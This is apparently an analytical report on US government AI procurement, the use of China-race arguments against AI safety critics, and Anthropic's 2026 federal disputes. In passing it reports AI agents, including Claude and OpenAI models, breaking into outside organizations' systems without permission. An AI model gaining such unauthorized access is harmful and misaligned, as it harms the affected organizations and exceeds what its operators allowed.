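In December 2025, OMB issued a memo on language models, though not on Grok specifically. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* put Trump's order into practice. Under the memo, suppliers measure political bias in their models and disclose the results to agencies that want to buy them, the Washington Examiner reported. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok objected that the memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinize existing contracts. Her second objection applies to Grok, whose deal was almost three months old when the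 memo came out.

In October 2026, the Pentagon told its buyers how to apply the memo. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that buyers must get enough information from a contractor to judge whether a model complies, and that the department gave them standard wording to request it. This is mostly a check on paperwork, and it covers only truthfulness and neutrality, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone build a bomb.

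GSA's new clause, mandatory for new AI contracts from October 19, goes further. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government "reserves the right" to run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of the model at any time. A supplier must also tell the government within seven days if a change to its model significantly weakens the safety guardrails, so the agency should now learn of such a change even if FedRAMP reviewers do not.

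The clause might soon cover many products already on the schedule. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts in an update on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. That would give the government a contractual right to test Grok.

The right to test models does not oblige GSA to test them, however. The reported terms don't require a supplier to pass a safety test before GSA lists its product, or require GSA to publish what it finds. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But she told Will that she wasn't sure what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and she worried that officials could use the phrase to reject companies over content they had chosen to call ideological. If she is right, the clause could let officials punish a company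 for a model they dislike without keeping dangerous models out.

### What a buyer can conclude

A company on GSA's list can truthfully claim that agencies may buy its product at a certain price under federal contract terms. If it also has FedRAMP authorization, it can claim that reviewers have examined how the service protects data. GSA's price list doesn't show that authorization, so a customer has to look it up separately.

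A federal listing by itself is almost no evidence that a model is reliable, and no evidence about whether it has dangerous capabilities. Being on USAi is somewhat better evidence, since a model has to pass GSA's evaluations to get there. In February 2026, Anthropic and Google had models on the platform and xAI did not. OpenAI's models were also missing, so a model's absence doesn't prove that it failed the evaluations.

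## How does criticism of these companies come to be called unpatriotic?

Elon Musk was probably the first critic of Stargate to be told to put America first, even though he had helped pay for Trump's campaign and was running the new administration's cost-cutting drive. Hours after the launch, he wrote on X that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman answered the next day that Musk was "wrong, as you surely know", and invited him to visit the first site, the Nashua Telegraph (2025) reported. Altman also called Stargate "great for the country". He acknowledged that what was good for the country wasn't always best for Musk's companies, but hoped that Musk would "mostly put" America (written as a flag emoji) first in his new role.

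This was a quarrel between business rivals about money, not about whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. Altman had a fair point about conflict of interest, because Musk held a government post while owning a company that competes with OpenAI. But that conflict didn't mean Musk was wrong about SoftBank's finances. Altman also treated what was good for Stargate as good for the United States, which made doubts about the project look like neglect of the country's interests.

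Musk replied by calling Altman a liar and questioning his loyalty, pointing to a 2016 post in which Altman wrote of a new project "to stop Trump", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk and tech leader Sam Altman get into war of words*. Trump didn't treat doubts about Stargate as disloyal. *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that he put Musk's criticism down to a grudge, saying "He hates one of the people".

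### From criticism to helping China

Altman's reply drew on the China-race argument, which officials and companies rarely spell out in full. Turned against critics, it goes like this:

1. Leading the world in AI is in America's national interest.
2. A few American companies keep the country in the lead.
3. Criticism slows those companies down.
4. Slowing them down harms the country, because China catches up.
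5. The critics are therefore helping China.

Few politicians in either party would dispute that leading in AI is in the national interest. AI is useful for weapons, espionage and economic growth, and anyone who worries about how the Chinese government would use it has a reason to want other countries to stay ahead of China. But a country can lead in a technology that harms its own people, and Americans also have an interest in not being hurt by AI.

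It is also mostly true that the lead depends on a few companies, but it doesn't depend on any single one. When OpenAI turned down the expansion next to its Abilene campus, Microsoft took the site within weeks. A customer who leaves OpenAI over safety will probably go to Anthropic or Google. Criticism of one company may therefore do little more than move business to another American company. This reasoning doesn't apply to a law that binds all of them or to a campaign against data centers in general.

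Whether criticism slows the companies depends on the critics. Opponents of data centers can slow construction, as Lordstown's ban on future data centers suggests. Safety critics often ask for less, such as publishing test results, which would take a company little time. But some critics want a slowdown, and in September 2026 they included the people running the companies. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that AI might be getting too powerful for humans to understand and monitor. This is a problem for the argument that criticism is unpatriotic, because that argument relies on these men to keep America ahead. If they want to go slower, either they are acting against their country or going slower is not obviously against its interests.

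The weakest step in the argument is the inference that slowing a company harms the country. Whether it does depends on the length of the delay, the size of the lead, and what the country gains from the delay. As an invented example, suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and critics persuade it to spend one extra month testing a model, leaving it seven months ahead. If a serious accident would lead to a six-month shutdown, the testing helps the company in the race as long as it lowers the chance of that accident by more than about 17 percentage points. That would be a large reduction for one month of testing. But a smaller one would justify the delay once we also count the harm the accident would do, which is what the critics mainly care about. If the lead were only one month, the same test would eliminate it.

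After two crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019. Boeing's European rival Airbus delivered more than twice as many aircraft as Boeing in 2019. A critic who had delayed the plane by a few months to get its flight software fixed would have slowed a major American exporter but greatly helped the country. Nobody could have known that for certain beforehand, and some delays bring no benefit.

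The argument also assumes that only America would slow down. Yet *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump was rejecting the idea of an international slowdown that September. A slowdown that bound both countries would not give China the lead. China might sign a treaty and then cheat, which is a serious objection to a particular treaty but not a reason to think that the people proposing one want China to win.

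The China-race argument is strongest when the lead is short, the delay is long, and whoever finishes first wins something enormous. Trump seems to believe the prize is enormous, since he wrote that September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a technology that powerful would also be very dangerous if it went wrong, so it is hard to believe both that AI will decide which country dominates the world and that fears about it are silly.

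A critic who helped China would not necessarily be unpatriotic, because they might have done so by accident. People on every side of most policy debates misjudge the consequences of their positions. Calling a critic disloyal requires some evidence of what they wanted.

### What officials and companies said in 2025

At the Stargate launch, Trump said he wanted AI to stay in the United States, but neither he nor the companies mentioned critics.

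Vice President JD Vance addressed AI safety three weeks later at an AI summit in Paris. He said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", but added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns. He also suggested that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He warned governments against buying technology from authoritarian regimes, an obvious reference to China. He made safety advocates sound timid and some of them self-interested, but he did not accuse them of working for another country.

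OpenAI came closer to the full argument in March 2025, in its submission to the White House on what would become the AI Action Plan. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data while American companies could not rely on fair use, the copyright exception they wanted for training, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also wanted relief from state AI laws, which it thought could undermine American leadership. Its opponents on copyright were mostly writers and publishers who wanted to be paid, but some of the state bills were about safety, so OpenAI was applying the same reasoning to safety rules. It argued that the rules would help China but did not question the motives of the people who supported them.

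In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and promised to remove red tape at the federal and state levels. It also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for testing frontier models for national security risks. Safety critics had been asking for both, so any argument that these requests help China would also apply to the White House.

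In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit a company, usually in ways that hurt its competitors. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about the dangers of AI. He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was harsh, but he was accusing Anthropic of greed, of helping itself by harming other American companies.

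None of these statements from 2025 amounts to calling safety critics traitors. Readers who remember them that way are probably drawing that conclusion themselves, which is easy to do because the speakers had supplied most of the steps leading to it.

### The "hoax" and the attack on effective altruism

The language got much harsher in September 2026, after AI agents hacked outside companies and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. On September 13, Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative" forces, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026). The next day he told critics to "BEWARE!" and wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it.

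Later that day, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he grouped these fears with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump also argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Sacks had been describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

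Trump's remark about China matters more here than his use of the word "hoax", because in it he claimed to know whom the critics were pleasing. "Hoax" is an accusation of lying, and he has used it for many things unrelated to foreign powers. He gave no evidence for the claim about China. Scribner reports that on the same day Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, also criticized the calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". Guo's statement may not reveal what Chinese leaders privately hope for, but it is the only evidence either way, and it weighs against Trump's claim.

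Other officials criticized effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. It began among philosophers at Oxford around 2009, and many members came to think that advanced AI might destroy humanity. In mid-September the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Forlini reports. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, called its ideology "dangerous".

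An outside political adviser to Trump expressed similar ideas in a memo that circulated among White House staff. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that the movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Amodei among the people who had built its network. An unnamed person close to the administration told the reporters that Amodei's "globalist approach to innovation" conflicted with the president's America First agenda.

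Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic has been distancing itself from the movement. But the company does have ties to it. The husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety. The movement also has critics unconnected to Trump. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

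The phrase about foreigners and citizens twists a view that many effective altruists hold, that a life in a poor country matters as much as one at home. People can find that view wrong or even offensive, but it has no bearing on whether an AI model can break into computer systems. Someone who puts Americans first could just as easily warn about that.

The hostility to Amodei himself was also flexible. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how, by September 28, he had gone from being the target of a smear campaign to having a private White House dinner with Trump. The day after that article appeared, Anthropic and five other companies signed an AI safety accord at the White House, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Officials who truly believed that Amodei was working against the country would presumably have kept him out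 of the White House.

### Who is "the enemy"?

On September 29, the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Earlier that month, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "fake", according to *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026).

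On October 8, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" "THE ENEMY!" He was talking about vocabulary, so the post doesn't show that he calls AI's critics enemies of the state. Taken literally, the label would apply to an Nvidia engineer who loves AI and calls it that, but not to an activist who warns that super intelligence will kill everyone. Trump didn't say what would happen to the people he had in mind (The Korea Times, *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The order binds only agencies, and the courts limit how far a president can press newspapers and companies to adopt a word (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, 2026).

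Some of those it does bind have been slow to comply. By December, Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that from 2027 Congress would not use the new name, except for models that come close to deserving it.

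The order may matter more because it redefines a word critics use. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outthinks people at nearly everything, which many of them fear most. Trump's order defines Super Intelligence as anything federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, so a program that sorts an agency's mail could qualify. Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that sounds like a ban on the chatbots in federal offices. Nobody has shown that Trump intended this confusion, and a simpler explanation is that he likes the word. Trump himself told reporters on December 4 that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful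 with that".

### Sorting the statements

| Speaker | Statement | Target | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, OpenAI and SoftBank, January 2025 | Stargate keeps AI in America and protects national security | Nobody | Praise that leaves critics out |
| Altman, January 2025 | Musk should "mostly put" America first | A business rival | Mild accusation of disloyalty |
| Vance, February 2025 | "Hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future | Safety advocates | Dismissal |
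| OpenAI, March 2025 | Limits on training data could end the race with China | Copyright rules | Claim about helping China |
| Sacks, October 2025 | Anthropic spreads fear to get rules that suit it | Anthropic | Charge of self-interest |
| Trump, September 2026 | Only China is happy about the "conspiracy" | Critics of AI and data centers | Claim about helping China |
| Department of War, September 2026 | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | A movement concerned with AI safety | Open accusation of disloyalty |
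| Trump's outside adviser, September 2026 | The movement puts "foreigners over citizens" | The movement and Amodei | Open accusation of disloyalty |
| Trump, October 2026 | People who say "artificial intelligence" are "THE ENEMY" | Users of the old term | Open accusation, unrelated to safety |

These open accusations of disloyalty against people worried about AI safety all date from September 2026. The Pentagon, which made the bluntest public accusations, had been fighting Anthropic for months over how the military could use Claude, so its officials had their own dispute to pursue. The adviser wrote the memo for colleagues and perhaps for Trump, and the public saw it only because somebody leaked it.

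Saying that critics help China is vaguer than calling them traitors, and probably more useful to the people who say it. The speaker only has to show that China might benefit from the criticism, and China might benefit from almost anything that goes wrong in the United States.

Praise that doesn't mention critics affects them less directly than an attack does. A listener who has often heard that Stargate protects the country is easier to persuade when somebody like Altman asks a critic to put the country first. But such praise shouldn't itself be counted as an attack, because that standard would also cover the routine praise at every ribbon-cutting.

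### Does China pay the critics?

An accusation of foreign funding is easier to check than one about patriotism, because payments leave records. In 2026 several politicians and investors claimed that foreigners were paying for the opposition to data centers, and Brumfiel (2026) looked into the claims for NPR in *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Sacks regularly hosts that there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party.

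Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, was more specific. His company is leading a data center project in Utah that was planned to cover about twice the area of Manhattan. After local opposition grew, he said his staff had studied internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consulting firm, Elevate Strategies.

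Both denied it. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at Elevate, said that nobody paid the firm for its posts about the data center, "let alone any foreign government". Elizabeth Hutchings of Alliance for a Better Utah recalled O'Leary claiming that millions of dollars had come from the Chinese Communist Party. Brumfiel checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years. Those documents can't rule out money that arrived in 2026, but they don't suggest a rich foreign backer. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions.

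Republicans in Congress focused on Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and gives to left-wing causes. In June, Senator Tom Cotton urged the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against American data centers that Singham had allegedly funded (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). A week later, *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign* (Johnson, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, alleged that a Shanghai-based American was using nonprofits to stir up opposition to AI to help China get ahead.

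*China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that in September, Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting tax-exempt groups for this purpose. The House letter on the subject asked the Internal Revenue Service to investigate the groups. According to ICNL, which tracks nonprofit law, the letter alleged that the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which Singham supports, had led campaigns against data centers.

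The letter relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and OpenAI. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the institute counted billions of dollars that Swiss, British and Chinese billionaires gave to groups it said were driving the campaign. That total is weak evidence about data centers, because large advocacy groups work on many issues, and the Swiss and British donations aren't evidence of a Chinese plot.

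OpenAI's report is better evidence, but for a smaller claim. The company had banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients, that posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. The posts got little attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no signs the operators had succeeded. OpenAI needs data centers and would gain if people blamed China for the opposition to them, so its conclusion that the posts had little effect is easy to believe.

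The evidence that Chinese money created the argument over data centers is weak, though there is good evidence that somebody in China tried to join it. Brumfiel cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building a data center in their area. Foreign propaganda is unlikely to have produced opposition that broad, and people who don't want higher electricity bills already have a reason to object. Some who share Smith's worries about competition with China also doubt the tactic. NOTUS mentions Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, who thinks the country desperately needs the data centers.

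These allegations also target people who object to data centers, most of whom are not safety critics. Trump combined the two groups when he wrote of one conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers". Reporters who traced the funding of safety groups described American donors. Crozier (2026) traced the backing to allies of Anthropic in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In a Stanford student paper, Wang (2026) wrote in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political committees, charities and research groups. Readers deserve to know who funds a warning, especially if the donor stands to gain from rules it might lead to. But funding and coordinating advocacy campaigns are ordinary parts of American politics.

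### Did the endorsement produce this language?

The China-race argument predates Stargate. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, captured by a photographer, included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A national commission on AI warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, in an essay that mocked people who feared the technology itself. In a 2024 article, Altman presented the future of AI as a choice between a democratic version and an authoritarian one.

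The habit of treating safety rules as the other side's politics also predates Trump's 2024 election win and his White House appearance with Altman. Just Security notes that the Republican platform of July 2024 described Biden's order on safe AI as a way of imposing "radical leftwing ideas".

The timing also counts against the endorsement as the main cause. The open accusations came 20 months after the press conference that launched Stargate and more than a year after the first one-dollar deals. They followed the hacking incidents and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, and came a few weeks before the midterm elections. Those events are much more likely triggers than the Stargate launch.

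Officials used this language to attack Anthropic's chief executive more than anyone else, even though GSA had a one-dollar deal with Anthropic too. Anthropic had questioned their policy of building fast with few rules. They were therefore defending that policy rather than the companies they had endorsed.

The endorsement may still have changed the tone. Trump had put his name to the data centers at the launch, which made it easier for him to take criticism of AI personally. When Trump began calling the warnings a hoax, Basu argued that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Basu is a journalist inferring Trump's motives, but Trump's posts fit this reading well, especially his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A president who favored the same policies but was less personally involved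 would probably also have warned about China, but might have been less likely to see a conspiracy.

Altman's reply to Musk is the clearest case of someone using the endorsed project against a critic. He called Stargate "great for the country" a day after the president announced it, when the phrase must have sounded almost like a statement of fact. He also asked Musk to put America first, which he probably would not have done over an ordinary lease on a data center in Texas.

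## Can the government withdraw its backing?

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, came close to asking for federal backing that the government could not easily withdraw. At a Wall Street Journal event, she suggested that Washington could provide "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen" for AI chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to a letter Warren (2026) later sent to Altman.

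A president can stop praising a company immediately, and an agency that drops a one-dollar chatbot loses little more than some convenience. A loan guarantee is harder to withdraw because it is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The government has to honor it for as long as the loan lasts, even if a later president dislikes the company.

### What a loan guarantee would have added

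Friar mentioned two advantages. A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper, because the lender has much less to fear if the company fails, and it lets the company borrow more against the same chips. Duffy, in *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*, compares it to parents co-signing a lease. For $10 billion worth of chips, with invented numbers, it might work like this:

| | No guarantee | Federal guarantee |
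|---|---|---|
| Investors put in | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Lender puts in | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Interest rate | 10% | 5% |
| Interest in the first year | $600 million | $450 million |
| *If the company soon fails and the chips sell for $3 billion:* | | |
| Investors lose | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Lender loses | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Taxpayers lose | Nothing | $6 billion |

The failure costs $7 billion with or without the guarantee, but the guarantee moves most of the loss to taxpayers. The government could charge a fee for taking the risk, but a fee high enough to cover that risk would cancel much of the company's saving.

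A guarantee would also have given officials a financial reason to hope that safety warnings were wrong. If delaying a dangerous model bankrupted a company whose debts the Treasury had guaranteed, the government would have to pay those debts. Public ownership creates a similar problem. Abdullahi noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (July 2026) that a government stake in OpenAI would raise questions about regulatory conflicts.

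Friar retracted her remark within hours, writing on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. On November 7, unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

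Warren pointed out that Altman had turned down a guarantee for OpenAI but not support for the industry, which would help OpenAI a great deal. Ten days before Altman's denial, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Warren puts that credit at 35%, so it could be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion project. Lehane also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electrical equipment such as transformers.

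She was right about the wording, but Altman said openly that the government might guarantee loans for new chip factories. Taxpayers would then lose money if a factory failed, which is a different risk from OpenAI failing. The tax credit would have been much closer to a subsidy for Stargate.

Sacks justified refusing a bailout by writing that the United States had at least five major frontier AI companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place". Someone who thinks that can be very enthusiastic about American AI without caring much whether OpenAI survives.

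A refusal before a crisis doesn't tell us much about what a government would do in one. Investors had long heard that the government did not guarantee the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it rescued both in 2008. In a November 2025 letter, Warren asked Sacks whether officials had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). He had not replied by late January. The people financing OpenAI's Ohio campus don't seem to have counted on an implicit backstop, since the project relies on Nvidia's guarantee.

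### How Anthropic lost its federal deal and got it back

By the end of August 2025, Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and a one-dollar deal covering all three branches of government. But it did not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Amodei three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion. FedScoop reported that Amodei refused on February 26, saying Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

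The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed the company from its catalog and from USAi within hours, and Gruenbaum announced that the one-dollar deal was over, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). In the agency's release, Forst said that GSA sided with Trump against "attempts to politicize" national security work. GSA justified the removal in the same release by citing Trump's AI Action Plan. Six months earlier, when it announced the one-dollar deal, GSA (2025) had said that buying Claude advanced the same plan.

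GSA did not claim that Claude worked badly. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had made it available to its staff of nearly 10,000, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had just used it to help plan a drive on Mars. Still, Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reported that the Treasury promised to drop it. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. His department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

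Anthropic got back on GSA's list because of a court order. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that paused Trump's directive. Citing the injunction, GSA then withdrew its February announcement and restored Anthropic to "the status quo in effect prior to February 27, 2026", including its place in the catalog. The agency gave no sign that it had changed its mind about the company. The one-dollar price returned too, and GSA was extending that offer by September.

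Lin ruled on the case itself on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it proper notice and failed to follow established procedures, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She noted that officials were discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's Mythos model, which they would hardly do if they truly feared sabotage.

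A month later, the Pentagon won in a different court. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2-1 that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

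Every AI company can influence its own models, so a future defense secretary could try the same argument against OpenAI or Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

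Officials elsewhere in the government kept using Claude. Anthropic reported that weekly users of Claude for Government grew about eightfold between February and October. On October 27, while the Pentagon case was still going on, GSA agreed to a new discount lasting until 2029. Lin's injunction had put Anthropic back in the catalog but didn't require GSA to negotiate a new price, so the new deal is better evidence than the return to the catalog that civilian officials wanted the product. They weren't entirely free to refuse, though, because not renewing after Lin's ruling might have looked like more retaliation.

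The one-dollar deal seems to have done nothing to protect Anthropic. Because the price was so low, ending the deal cost the Treasury nothing, and GSA did it in less than a day. A judge's reading of the First Amendment helped the company, and it probably also helped that agencies found Claude useful.

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms would justify the Pentagon in buying from another company, as Lin said, but it doesn't explain why Trump also told NASA and the Treasury to stop using Claude, since neither was asking for autonomous weapons.

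### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed a safety agreement with Trump at the White House. The other signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company training and deploying frontier models should set up:

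1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

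The companies also agreed to make sure their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had already disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord has no legal force. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments "voluntary on behalf of the industry", and Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump also called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories left room for later laws with the line "it may make sense to codify these steps".

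Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026) that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes companies into unsafe decisions. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's steps, according to the Associated Press.

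The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had achieved. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu.

On paper, the accord concedes a good deal to the critics. Fifteen days after calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", Trump signed the accord, which accepts that models can do dangerous things their makers didn't intend and that an outsider should check the makers' work. The board committee could be useful too. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team might have acted on those warnings, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

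However, the accord serves as a public endorsement, and a more useful one than a listing in GSA's catalog. A company accused of recklessness can now answer that it has signed a safety agreement with the president, and it could say so from the first day, before any audit.

Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but the law requires public companies to be audited and to publish the result, and a regulator oversees the auditors. The reported terms of the accord don't establish who chooses the AI auditor, what standard applies, whether the findings will be public, or what happens to a company that fails. So far, the companies have received credit for audits they haven't had. The accord will have been a real concession if an auditor publishes a critical report and a company delays a model because of it.

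### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The accord relies on companies to police themselves, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

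These demands are not findings, and the FTC may never bring a case. But OpenAI had to answer questions about its safety record, despite having received more presidential praise than perhaps any other AI company. Anthropic's executives also came under scrutiny in October, even though the company had signed the accord in September. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

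Trump's language softened somewhat from "hoax" in November, but policy changed little and his promise to keep the rules light still stood. Early that month, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he means guardrails that companies build for themselves, as in the accord.

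### Backing an industry or a company

The administration has been much more loyal to the AI industry than to any company in it. Trump kept opposing strict regulation through the hacking incidents and the calls for a slowdown. But he turned against Anthropic within days, and Sacks was prepared to let OpenAI fail.

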